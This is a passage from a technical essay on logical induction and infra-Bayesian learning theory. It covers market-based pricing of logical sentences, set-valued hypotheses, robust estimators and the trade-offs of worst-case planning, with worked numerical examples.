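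### Prices at which an order gains nothing

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion for any deductive process. Their program reads each day's orders before it sets the prices. Take a single order, and let $T(p)[\phi]$ be the number of shares of sentence $\phi$ that it buys at prices $p$, with a negative number for a sale. Now adjust every price by adding the number of shares demanded and keeping the result between 0 and 1:

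$$p(\phi)\ \longmapsto\ \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p(\phi)+T(p)[\phi])\big).$$

This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the order for each sentence is to make no trade, buy at 1 or sell at 0. None of these can make a profit, because a share is never worth more than 1 or less than 0. Defensive forecasting uses the same argument for one event at a time.

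Let $p$ be the price of $A$ and $q$ the price of "not $A$", and combine the orders of two traders. The first buys $0.6-p$ shares of $A$ and none of "not $A$". The second uses only the fact that exactly one of the two sentences is true, and buys $1-p-q$ shares of each. The only prices the map leaves unchanged are $p=0.6$ and $q=0.4$. The first trader's estimate for $A$ therefore also determines the price of "not $A$", which that trader does not trade.

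Without continuity, such prices need not exist. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5" when its price is below 0.5 and sell it otherwise. This trader wins at any price. If its trades must vary continuously with the price, there has to be a price at which it stops buying before it starts selling. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 0.5 so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on. Reflective oracles avoid the same paradox by answering at random.

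The exact fixed point may include irrational prices, so the program searches for rational prices at which the order gains at most $2^{-n}$ on day $n$ under any truth assignment. The gains over all days then add up to less than 1.

### Budgets for the pool

The program combines all efficient traders into a pool and sets prices against the pool's total order, so as to defeat them all at once. It lists all the traders and lets the $k$-th one join on day $k$. But limiting the pool's gain isn't enough, because one trader could win an unlimited amount while others lose just as much.

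Budgets prevent this. A trader with a budget of $b$ has its order scaled down whenever the full order could take its worth below $-b$ under an open truth assignment. Since nobody knows in advance how much a good trader needs to risk, the pool contains a copy of every trader for every whole-number budget. It multiplies the orders of trader $k$ with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$, so all the copies together can lose at most

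$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2.$$

The pool gains at most 1 and the other copies lose at most 2, so no copy's scaled gain can exceed 3. Before scaling, the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ can never be worth more than $3\cdot2^{k+b}$. If a trader exploited the market, its worth would have a lower bound but no upper bound. A copy with a large enough budget would make the same trades as that trader after joining, so its worth would also have no upper bound. This contradicts the limit above, so no efficient trader exploits the market. The limit is loose, since it allows the tenth trader's copy with a budget of 5 to win up to 98,304.

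### Where the prices settle

The price of every sentence converges. Suppose instead that a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever. A trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high, without any view on whether the sentence is true. To keep its order continuous, it would buy gradually as the price fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and sell gradually as it rose from 0.55 to 0.60, which still earns at least 0.10 per cycle. It would never hold more than one share, so its risk would be limited while its cash grew without end. The criterion rules this out, so the price can't keep swinging.

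The limits of the prices form a probability distribution over the complete truth assignments consistent with the axioms. For example, the price of every theorem tends to 1. If it settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain 0.10 a day by buying one share every day.

The inductor's prices for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limits strictly between 0 and 1. If such a price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8 and so on. It would spend at most 1 in total and own an unlimited number of shares, each always worth 1 under some truth assignment not yet ruled out. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement that it is consistent is one such sentence. The inductor's price for "Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols" tends to 1 for any computable function $f$, however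 fast it grows, but its price for consistency in general doesn't. Some philosophers require a reasoner to become certain of a general law as it checks every instance. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the limit can do this.

### Predictions that come before the proofs

A slow program could get the right limit for every theorem by pricing each sentence at 0 until a proof appears, then at 1. A logical inductor must also learn patterns before proofs appear. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no single proof covers all inputs. For each $n$, the sentence "on input $n$ the output is 0, 1 or 2" has a proof, which may consist of running the program for longer than the age of the universe. The inductor's price for the $n$-th sentence on day $n$ nevertheless tends to 1. If it kept dropping below 0.95, a trader could buy one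 share, wait for the proof, collect at least 0.05 and repeat.

This holds for every sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however hard they are to prove. The sum of the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also approaches 1, even when the inductor can't determine which is right.

If the only pattern a logical inductor can efficiently find in a sequence of sentences is the frequency of true ones, its prices converge to that frequency. Let the $n$-th sentence say that a certain digit of pi is a 7, with the digit's position increasing so fast that nobody can compute the digit by day $n$. Suppose that a tenth of the sentences are true, and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different share of true sentences. The price on day $n$ then tends to 0.1. If it kept returning to 0.08,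 a trader could buy at those times and gain 0.02 per share on average. The condition is plausible for pi, but nobody has proved even that a tenth of its digits are 7s.

The inductor's probabilities can look badly calibrated and still be reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each cluster are all true if a particular distant digit of pi is even and all false otherwise. The tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, 90% of the total so far. If they are true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, although the inductor assigned most of them probabilities near 0.5. With the coin whose flips came in runs of doubling length, the learner saw each flip and could predict a repeat. Here the inductor learns the answers far too late to do that, so 0.5 is the best available probability.

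An inductor can also predict observations. Add symbols $b_1,b_2,\dots$ about which the axioms say nothing, and let $P_\infty(x)$ be the limit price of the sentence that they match a string of bits $x$. If $M$ is the universal semimeasure behind Solomonoff induction, there is a constant $C>0$ such that

$$P_\infty(x)>C\,M(x)\quad\text{for every finite string } x.$$

Taking logarithms shows that the total log loss of $P_\infty$ exceeds Solomonoff induction's by at most $\ln(1/C)$ on any data. The reverse inequality fails for every constant, because $P_\infty$ gives positive probability to the set of complete theories that extend Peano arithmetic, while $M$ gives it none. $P_\infty$ also has no semimeasure loss, so there is no missing probability to interpret. But no program can compute $P_\infty$ exactly, and on any given day the inductor has only an approximation to it.

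### Tests in place of a true hypothesis

The guarantees of logical induction don't require a hypothesis that is true of the whole world. No class of computable hypotheses can be realizable for arithmetic, since no program can correctly label every sentence as true or false. A logical inductor uses traders instead of hypotheses, and each trader only has to find one kind of error. For example, a trader can compare a sentence with its double negation without using the sentence's meaning.

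A trader can bet on some sentences and ignore others, just as Kosoy's set-valued hypothesis can say that every even bit is 0 and leave the odd bits unconstrained. A trader that uses this regularity bets only on the even bits. The prediction market in Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has a similar design. In logical induction, though, the trading produces a single probability for each sentence.

The logical induction criterion replaces the assumption that the truth is in the class with a choice of which errors matter. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) makes the effect of that choice precise in a simpler market, where each bit of a sequence moves the price of one asset up or down by a fixed percentage. The sequence meets a standard definition of randomness, called computable randomness, if and only if every computable trader with limited credit has limited gains.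 Other classes of betting strategy correspond to other definitions of randomness. Likewise, a logical inductor's prices are free only of errors that polynomial-time traders can turn into unlimited profit, so it may miss a pattern that takes exponential time to detect.

### Guarantees without dates

These theorems don't specify when the properties they guarantee will start to hold. Setting all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on any finite number of days would not stop it from satisfying the criterion, so a market can have absurd prices for its first billion days and still be a logical inductor.

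Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function can take any theorem and any level below 1, such as 0.99, and give a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. Such a function would make it possible to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. A program could search for a proof of the sentence while also checking, for levels closer and closer to 1, whether the price falls below the level after the day the function gives. If the sentence is a theorem, the program finds a proof. If it isn't, its price has a limit below 1, so the program eventually finds a price below one of the levels. No program can decide this for every sentence, so the function can't exist.

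Slow proofs can also delay the correction of errors. Suppose the proof of the $n$-th sentence in a pattern appears on day $2^n$, and a trader holds one share at a time. The trader buys a share in the tenth sentence on day 10 and collects on day 1,024. It then buys a share in the 1,024th sentence, whose proof appears after more than $10^{308}$ days. Cleverer traders would profit sooner, but the theorem gives no bound on when. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory lacks effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task, and upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do.

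Early prices may be based on almost no evidence. In the algorithm, a sentence that appears in no order has a price of 0, and its negation can have a price of 0 on the same day. A price of 0.1 can reflect long experience with distant digits, or only the first few traders on the list. A defender of intervals can object that the number alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The inductor can express the difference by pricing sentences about its own later prices. It can give a high probability to "my price for this digit will still be close to 0.1 on day $2n$" and a low one to the same sentence about a new conjecture. Its current price also comes to match the price it expects to have later. But these prices aren't guaranteed to be accurate by any particular day either.

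A measure of incoherence that works at a single moment is more useful for testing a real system. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes one for language models. It treats a model's probabilities for a finite set $\Phi$ of logically related sentences as prices $q(\phi)$ and calculates the largest profit that a trader can guarantee with a total position of at most one share:

$$\max_{\sum|x_\phi|\le1}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_{\phi\in\Phi} x_\phi\,\big(w(\phi)-q(\phi)\big),$$

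where $x_\phi$ is the number of shares bought and $w$ ranges over the consistent truth assignments. If a model gives both a sentence and its negation a probability of 0.6, a trader can sell half a share of each for 0.60 in total and pay out 0.50, which guarantees 0.10. The paper also restricts the traders to limited classes, as logical induction does. A low score means that such traders can't catch the model contradicting itself, but a coherent model can still be wrong about the world.

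### From prices to actions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences, but it doesn't choose actions or decide which sentences are worth more computation. An agent that does choose actions could still use the inductor's probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers programs that play a game after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, searches up to a limit for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A logical inductor could instead supply a probability that the opponent will cooperate while the search continues. To choose well, the agent would also need to know how the opponent's move depends on its own, which it can't learn from the probability of that one sentence.

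An agent that trusts prices no efficient trader can exploit can still lose to an opponent with more computing power. Suppose Omega has computed the distant digits of pi and sells tickets for 0.09 that pay 1 if a particular digit is a 7, but only offers tickets for digits that aren't 7. An agent that trusts the inductor's price of 0.1 buys every ticket and loses 90 on a thousand of them. The theorem about frequencies doesn't cover this case, because no efficient program can list the digits Omega will choose. A maximin reasoner whose probability interval for each digit being a 7 runs from 0 to 1 buys no tickets.

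The criterion in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies to actions and avoids this loss without an interval. It requires, roughly, that an agent test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose predictions of high reward prove accurate. Like a trader, a hypothesis doesn't have to describe the world. One that recommends buying Omega's tickets predicts a gain of 0.01 on each, but the result is a loss of 0.09, so the agent stops following it and buys only in occasional tests. The agent learns to refuse without knowing any of the digits, provided that it sees the result of each ticket.

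Testing every hypothesis forever is a problem if one bad test can do permanent damage. The regret guarantees that assume no mistake is irreversible have the same weakness. Short tests can also mislead the agent when the environment reacts to its actions. Against tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has been defecting gets 0 in the first round it cooperates. If the test ends there, a hypothesis that predicted 3 per round for cooperating appears to have failed, even though cooperating for longer would have earned 3 in every later round.

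Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies that such agents can converge to when several of them play each other. A folk theorem is a result that many different outcomes of a repeated game can be stable, so the criterion alone may not determine whether two such agents end up cooperating.

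## Whether set-valued hypotheses require set-valued beliefs

The traders in logical induction resemble set-valued hypotheses, but the market still gives each sentence a single probability, so set-valued hypotheses and single-probability beliefs may be more compatible than they look. A learner could have sets as its hypotheses and still assign one probability to each event. This works for prediction, but sets become relevant again when the learner has to choose actions.

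### One forecast that approaches many sets

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, proved the result for prediction three years before the infra-Bayesianism posts. The forecaster watches an endless sequence and, before each entry, announces one probability distribution over the whole future. Its hypotheses are a list of convex sets of distributions. If the true distribution lies in one or more of these sets, then with probability 1 the forecasts converge to each set that contains it.

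In Kosoy's example, the entries are numbered from 0 and each odd entry copies the even one before it, a pattern that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn. Nature may choose the even entries after seeing the forecasts. The forecaster's probability that the next odd entry will be a copy tends to 1, and so does its probability for the copy any fixed number of steps later. The forecaster must also announce probabilities for the even entries, but the theorem doesn't determine them. Kusum's mixture with a reflective oracle is another sharp forecaster that learns such patterns.

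The proof uses gamblers, as logical induction does. If a forecast lies outside a convex set, some bet looks fair to the forecaster but has a positive expected gain under every distribution in the set. For example, if the forecast for heads is 0.75 and the set allows 0.4 to 0.6, a gambler can sell heads tickets at 0.75 for an expected gain of at least 0.15 per ticket, whichever probability in that range nature uses. Kosoy adapts logical induction's fixed-point argument and budgets to show that a single forecaster can keep every gambler on the list from making an unlimited profit with limited debt. If the forecasts kept straying from a true set, that set's gamblers would make such a profit, so the forecasts must approach the set. The gamblers use the sets to find their bets, but the forecaster only needs one distribution at which the combined bets can't win.

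If the learner in the copying example only needs to predict the next entry, it can use an older method called sleeping experts, in which each expert predicts in some rounds and abstains in others. Kosoy's hypotheses can also leave part of a single observation unpredicted. If the possible observations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a hypothesis can specify that the next one will be odd without specifying whether it will be 1 or 3. Another can specify that each of three possible outcomes always has a probability of at least 0.1, which is true of any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

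The theorem gives no rate of convergence and doesn't account for how much computation the forecaster needs. The forecaster must also choose in advance how much weight to give the distant future, and its forecasts may stay unreliable beyond the horizon this sets. By contrast, the forecasts of a Bayesian who has learned the true hypothesis become reliable arbitrarily far ahead.

### A market of bettors

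Appel and Kosoy's Robust Universal Estimator is an algorithm with an error bound. It assigns one bettor to each set-valued hypothesis in a finite class $\mathcal H$, and the bettors' wealth adds up to 1. Before each round, the market announces a distribution over outcomes for each action, and the bettors whose sets don't contain that distribution bet against it.

Let $m$ be the market's distribution for the chosen action, and let $b$ be the member of a bettor's set that is closest to it. The algorithm measures closeness by the squared Hellinger distance,

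$$d^2(m,b)=1-\sum_o\sqrt{m(o)\,b(o)},$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common. After outcome $o$, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{b(o)}{m(o)}}+d^2(m,b).$$

Suppose a hypothesis allows any chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.6, and the market's probability is 0.75. The closest member of the set is 0.6, at a squared distance of 0.013. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.6/0.75}+0.013\approx0.91$ on heads and by $\sqrt{0.4/0.25}+0.013\approx1.28$ on tails. If the chance of heads were 0.75, the average factor would be 1, so the bet is fair at the market's odds. If the hypothesis is true, the average is at least about 1.06. When the market's probability is inside the interval, it is itself the closest member, so the factor is 1 for both outcomes.

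Bayesian updating multiplies the weight on a sharp hypothesis by the ratio $b(o)/m(o)$. The market therefore resembles a Bayes mixture in which a hypothesis can keep its weight unchanged in a round when the forecast is consistent with it.

The market's forecast is the probability that keeps total wealth the same whatever the outcome. Suppose two bettors each start with wealth 0.5, one for the hypothesis that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other for the hypothesis that it is between 0.7 and 0.9. The market's probability of heads is then 0.651. After heads, the first bettor's wealth falls to 0.481 and the second's rises to 0.519. After tails, the first has 0.536 and the second has 0.464.

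No bettor can own more than all the wealth, so the market can't keep making forecasts on which a true hypothesis's bettor profits. Appel and Kosoy prove that for any true hypothesis in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total squared distance from the forecasts to that hypothesis is at most

$$\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},$$

however many rounds there are. With 16 hypotheses and $\delta=0.05$, this is 6.5. A forecast of 0.75 adds 0.013 per round if the true hypothesis is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, so the market can make that forecast in at most about 500 rounds. The bound is close to the one for ordinary Bayesian updating, so the openness of the hypotheses costs almost nothing in accuracy.

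Sets also help with approximation. To handle an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy choose a finite number of hypotheses so that every other hypothesis in the class is near one of them. They then enlarge each chosen hypothesis to include all distributions within a small distance of it. If the true hypothesis is near a chosen one, the enlarged version is exactly true, and the market can treat it like any other hypothesis.

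### The pessimistic bettor

A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still mislead the learner about its reward. In Appel and Kosoy's example, the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the real reward is always 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor can't profit by betting against it. But the learner uses the forecasts to choose its actions, so it may keep choosing this arm because it expects 0.9. With sharp hypotheses this can't go on for long, because an accurate forecast of the outcomes is also an accurate forecast of the reward.

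The algorithm therefore includes a bettor who wins whenever the reward is lower than the market predicted. Over $T$ rounds, its wealth changes in each round by the factor

$$1+\varepsilon\,(\text{predicted reward}-\text{actual reward}),\qquad \varepsilon=\min\Big(\tfrac12,\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{T}}\Big).$$

When $T$ is 10,000, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0083. The pessimist starts with about half of all the wealth. If the market kept predicting 0.9, the pessimist would own everything after about 830 rounds, so the market has to lower its prediction before then. With $\delta=0.05$, the total overstatement over 10,000 rounds is at most about 411, or 0.04 per round.

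The pessimist also affects which point of a set the market forecasts. Suppose the arm pays either 1 or nothing, and the only other bettor has the same wealth as the pessimist and the hypothesis that the expected payoff is at least 0.7. The market's first forecast is then 0.697, almost exactly the worst case that the hypothesis allows. The worst-case rule therefore determines the forecast, even though the forecast is a single number.

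### The set returns when the learner acts

A learner that always takes the action with the highest forecast reward can get stuck. Suppose arm A's average reward is 0.65, and the learner knows this. Arm B's average is between 0.4 and 0.6 under one hypothesis and between 0.7 and 0.9 under another, and the market's forecast for B is 0.6. The learner chooses A forever, so it never gets the data that could correct the forecast. If the second hypothesis is true, it loses an average of at least 0.05 per round.

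The learner needs a way to compare its forecast with the hypotheses that might still be true. For sharp hypotheses, Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, define

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\hat M)=\min_{p}\ \max_{M}\Big\{E_{a\sim p}\big[V_M-r_M(a)\big]\ :\ E_{a\sim p}\big[d^2(M(a),\hat M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

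Here $\hat M$ is the learner's estimate, $p$ gives the probability that the learner takes each action, $r_M(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ under hypothesis $M$, and $V_M$ is the reward of the best action under $M$. The maximum covers only the hypotheses that the learner's actions would barely distinguish from its estimate. For each hypothesis, a good $p$ either earns nearly the best reward or produces data that would refute the hypothesis.

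For set-valued hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy use their one-way distance from the estimate to the set, and $V_M$ becomes the reward the hypothesis guarantees. The learner compares $V_M$ with the reward its estimate predicts, so an overoptimistic market would be harmful. Appel and Kosoy also soften the cut-off, so a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance has weight one half instead of zero.

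Their version of the Estimations to Decisions algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Take the market's forecast for every action.
2. Choose the action probabilities that minimise the coefficient over the hypotheses still in play.
3. Take an action, observe the outcome and update the bettors' wealth.
4. For each hypothesis, add up its squared distances from all the forecasts so far. Drop the hypothesis if the total exceeds the market's error bound, then return to step 1.

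A true hypothesis remains after step 4 with probability at least $1-\delta$, because its total rarely exceeds the bound. The learner therefore keeps a confidence set of set-valued hypotheses.

Suppose the two-arm example has 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$. The algorithm chooses B in about 28% of rounds. If the forecast stays at 0.6, the learner drops the second hypothesis after about 2,800 rounds, about 790 of them spent on B, and then always chooses A. If B's average really is 0.6, the learner loses about 40 in total by trying it, whereas it would have lost at least 500 by ignoring B if the second hypothesis had been true.

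Appel and Kosoy also ask whether the decision problem would be easier or harder if the estimate could be a set. They prove that every set-valued estimate contains a sharp estimate with a coefficient at least as high. Sharp estimates are therefore the hardest case, and a bound that holds for all of them also holds for every set-valued estimate. A particular set-valued estimate may still have a lower coefficient than the sharp ones inside it, so the result doesn't imply that a learner should prefer sharp estimates. But a set is also harder to keep accurate, because all of its members must be close to the true hypothesis. In Appel and Kosoy's theory, letting the market announce sets doesn't improve the worst-case bound.

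### A prior for every worst case

A more general argument for sharp beliefs builds on the work of Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s and treated statistics as a game against nature. Under broad conditions, the lowest loss a statistician can guarantee in the worst case equals the loss a Bayesian expects under the least favourable prior, which is the prior that makes the Bayesian's expected loss largest. Huber's least favourable pair is an example from hypothesis testing. So a learner that wants the best worst-case guarantee can apparently get it by adopting one prior and acting as a Bayesian.

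Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, proved the corresponding result for hindsight regret. Let $\ell(z,f)$ be the loss of prediction $f$ when the outcome is $z$. The lowest regret that a learner can guarantee over $T$ rounds against any sequence is

$$\max_{\mathbf p}\ E_{\mathbf p}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{f}E\big[\ell(Z_t,f)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}\big]-\min_f\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(Z_t,f)\Big],$$

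where $\mathbf p$ ranges over all joint distributions of the outcomes $Z_1,\dots,Z_T$. In this version of the game, nature announces $\mathbf p$ at the start and the learner makes the best prediction in each round given $\mathbf p$ and the outcomes so far.

The proof works backwards from the last round. Nature does no better by randomising its last move, so letting it pick a distribution instead of an outcome doesn't change the value of the game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the value also stays the same if nature reveals this distribution before the learner predicts. The same steps apply to each earlier round. The theorem requires the learner's possible predictions to form a convex set and the loss to be convex in the prediction, but the loss needn't be convex if the learner can randomise.

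An example with two coin flips illustrates the result and its limits. In each round, the learner names a probability of heads and loses the probability it gave to the side that didn't come up. Each rival must name the same probability in both rounds. If nature flips a fair coin, every prediction loses 0.5 on average, so the learner loses 1 on average over the two rounds. The best rival in hindsight loses 0 if the flips match and 1 if they differ, or 0.5 on average. The learner's average regret is 0.5, and no distribution over the flips forces a higher one.

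The learner can keep its regret at 0.5 on every sequence by predicting 0.5 for the first flip and then predicting with certainty that the second will match it. But every strategy is Bayes-optimal under the fair-coin prior, including predicting 0.5 and then predicting with certainty that the second flip will be different, which has a regret of 1.5 after two heads. The least favourable prior identifies the best guarantee, but a strategy that is optimal under that prior may not achieve it. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010) describes results of this kind as non-constructive because nature's best strategy doesn't reveal the learner's. Rakhlin and colleagues later found ways to turn the argument into algorithms.

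### Beliefs computed for each round

Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, avoid the problem by computing a new least favourable belief in every round. Their learner sees only the results of its own decisions. Let $q$ be its current probabilities for which decision is best, and $p$ its probabilities for what to do next. It looks for a joint distribution $\nu$ over the environment $M$ and the best decision $\pi^*$ that maximises

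$$E\Big[f_M(\pi^*)-f_M(\pi)-\frac1\eta\,D\big(\nu_{\pi^*\mid\pi,o}\,\|\,q\big)\Big].$$

The learner draws a decision $\pi$ from $p$ and observes $o$, and $f_M$ gives the average reward in $M$. The first two terms are the regret of the next decision. The third measures how far the learner's probabilities for the best decision move from their current values after the observation, as a relative entropy divided by a learning rate $\eta$. The belief that maximises the whole expression describes an environment in which the learner has high regret and learns little about the best decision.

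In the simplest version, the learner starts with equal probabilities for all decisions and uses $q$ as its action probabilities $p$. It computes the belief, draws a decision at random from $p$, observes the result and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. The updated probabilities that each decision is best become its action probabilities in the next round, and it discards the rest of the belief. With $K$ actions, its hindsight regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{KT\log K}$, even if an adversary changes the rewards. Thompson sampling has a similar guarantee only if the environment is drawn from its prior. In Xu and Zeevi's experiments on actions that pay either 1 or nothing, this method did about as well as Thompson sampling when the payoff probabilities stayed fixed and better when they changed.

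A learner can therefore use Bayes' rule in every round without storing a set or trusting a prior. But this guarantee concerns hindsight regret, so it has the usual difficulties when the environment reacts to the learner. It also assumes that each round's environment belongs to a known class, although that class can include every possible probability of reward.

### Why a least favourable prior is not a belief

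The beliefs these methods compute depend on the learner's decision problem as well as its evidence. For example, suppose the interval is from 0.4 to 0.6 and a ticket that pays 1 costs 0.45.

| What the learner may do | Least favourable chance of heads |
|---|---|
| Buy a heads ticket or decline | 0.4 |
| Buy a tails ticket or decline | 0.6 |
| Buy one ticket of either kind, choosing at random if it likes | 0.5 |

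The evidence about the coin is the same in every row. Someone with a sharp belief would use one of these numbers for all three offers, so they can't decline both separate offers as the maximin learner does.

Xu and Zeevi's beliefs depend on the learner's current action probabilities and learning rate, so two learners with identical data can compute different beliefs. Abernethy and colleagues give an example where it matters which predictions the learner is compared with. A target moves steadily from one end of a range to the other, with a little randomness at each step. A learner who knew this would beat every fixed prediction, so its regret against them would be negative, and nature would never choose such a target to maximise regret. The least favourable prior would therefore leave out this kind of drift even if the learner had good reason to expect it.

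A defender of sharp beliefs can reply that the learner should treat all its future offers as one large problem and find a single least favourable prior for it. If the learner knows that it will be able to buy both tickets for 0.90 in total, it will buy them under any prior. In a fixed problem, the disagreement may therefore make no difference to behaviour, since the same strategy can be both maximin over a set and Bayes-optimal under one distribution. But the learner must know the whole list of offers before computing this prior, and a different list may require a different prior. The defining feature of a sharp believer is that it is committed to the same probabilities whatever the offers turn out to be.

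### What would settle the question

Prediction does not, in principle, require set-valued beliefs, because a single forecast can approach every true set-valued hypothesis. For action, if an algorithm that stored only its own action probabilities, as Xu and Zeevi's does, matched Appel and Kosoy's maximin regret for set-valued hypotheses, then keeping the set of surviving hypotheses would be only a convenience. A proof that every such algorithm must have much higher regret would show that the set contains information the learner needs.

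Current bounds are too loose to decide between these possibilities. For sharp hypotheses, the upper and lower bounds of Foster and colleagues agree up to logarithmic factors, except for a term for estimating the environment. For set-valued hypotheses the gap is wider. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, Appel and Kosoy's upper bound on regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, ignoring the estimation term, while their lower bound grows as $\sqrt T$.

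## What worst-case planning gains and costs

In prediction, a single forecast can do most of what a set of models can, so the case for keeping a set depends on how it helps a learner choose actions. Planning for the worst model in the set protects the learner from what it can't predict. Critics say that the learner gives up too much for this protection, or that the protection fails when the learner needs it.

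### A stroke in the next minute

Critics of infra-Bayesianism argue that the worst case is a poor guide because it can be arbitrarily far from the average case. They point out that anyone might have a stroke in the next minute, but people don't plan around it.

Defenders reply that an infra-Bayesian learner has a prior over many hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one, so it assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. For example, one hypothesis may limit the chance of a stroke to one in a million per hour, and a learner that has learned this will plan for a risk no higher than that.

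This reply works better for some harms than for others. If the stroke could happen whatever the learner does, a hypothesis that leaves the learner's health entirely open gives every plan the same worst case, so the other hypotheses decide the choice.

Now suppose the harm depends on the action. A plan gains 1 per round but loses 1,000 in a bad round. The learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, the chance of a bad round is at most one in a million. Under the second, it could be anything. For a single round, the plan is worth about $-500$ in the worst case, so the learner declines. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner can follow the plan until the first bad round and then stop. This loses at most 1,000 under the second hypothesis and gains about 9,900 under the first, so the learner tries it.

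The reply is weakest for irreversible harms. Suppose a bad round also ends a life worth 5 per round. The possible loss under the open hypothesis is now about 50,000, and the learner follows the plan only if it gives that hypothesis a weight below about one in six. Watching for longer first doesn't help, because an unconstrained nature could withhold the bad round until the learner takes the risk. The decision therefore depends on the prior, as it does for a Bayesian.

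### When the set leaves out the truth

A learner whose hypotheses omit the truth can miscalculate its worst case. Suppose its only hypothesis is that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but the real chance is 0.3. Under this hypothesis, a ticket that costs 0.35 and pays 1 on heads has a worst-case expected profit of 0.05, so the learner buys it and loses 0.05 per toss on average. A Bayesian who considers only the chances 0.4 and 0.6 also buys the ticket and has the same average loss.

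Defenders answer that they assume only that the world has some regularities worth exploiting that take little computation, not that the whole world takes little computation. This is far easier to believe, but the regularities also have to cover enough of what the learner cares about. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* tests how much is enough, using sequences that lie outside the learner's class. In each test, one action's loss is always 1 higher than the other's, and a good learner should stop taking the worse action.

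### Three sequences that fool a learner

One test uses a policy that takes the worse action for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1. Low regret on every coin with a fixed bias doesn't rule out this policy.

Intervals remove this flaw only when the stakes are low. Suppose the learner loses $c$ for each 1, and take the hypothesis that leaves every bit open. Under the bad policy, the learner loses $c/2+1$ per round if nature keeps the bits alternating and $c$ per round if nature shows only 1s. Alternating is worse only if $c$ is below 2. In that case the bad policy has a regret of $1-c/2$ per round on the open hypothesis, so a learner with low regret can't use it. In the essay's example $c$ is 10, so only 1s is the worst case and the flaw remains. Narrower intervals don't help. If the chance of a 1 can never exceed 0.99, nature can keep the pattern going for at most about 200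 rounds on average, and the policy's regret is negligible over a long life. Adding the hypothesis "the bits alternate" removes the flaw, but it would do the same for a learner with only sharp hypotheses.

Sets are more useful on the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position. When each 1 added 5 to the learner's loss, a hypothesis that fixes the 0s at multiples of 4 and 9 was enough to rule out the flaw. If each 1 adds $c$ instead, nature loses $0.059c$ per round but gains 1 by producing the pattern rather than putting a 1 at every open position, so the hypothesis works only if $c$ is below about 17. Also fixing the 0s at multiples of 25 raises the limit to about 31. A learner that cares more about the part it can't predict therefore needs a hypothesis that explains more of the sequence.

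A later essay by the same author, *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, turns the square-free sequence into a guessing game in which each wrong guess adds 1 to the loss. Low regret on every finite-state machine still allows a policy that guesses every digit wrong. Low regret on the hypothesis "every fourth digit is 0 and the rest are open" rules this policy out, because someone who knew the hypothesis could be sure of a quarter of the digits. But the guarantee covers only the total loss, so the learner may guess 1 every time, which is right for 61% of digits and wrong for every fourth one.

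The essay describes this as only moderately satisfying. Kosoy is content with it because overall success matters, and a wrong guess on one digit might make others easier to guess. But a quarter is a weak guarantee, since coin flips would get half of the digits right. It is so low because nature in this theory foresees every guess. If nature couldn't foresee a coin flip, the same hypothesis would guarantee five eighths, slightly more than always guessing 1 would.

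In the third test, the learner loses 10 for each 1, and its actions don't affect the bits. The bits happen to spell out a message in Morse code, which says that a long run of 0s will follow if the learner takes the worse action until round 1,000. This promise is false, and a new one follows for round 10,000. A Bayesian complies each time if its prior favours hypotheses in which such promises are kept and gives almost no weight to any other source of Morse code. If it discounts the future with an effective lifespan of a million rounds, and in round $t$ it sees an even chance that complying will prevent a loss of 10 in round $10t$, it keeps complying until about round 179,000.

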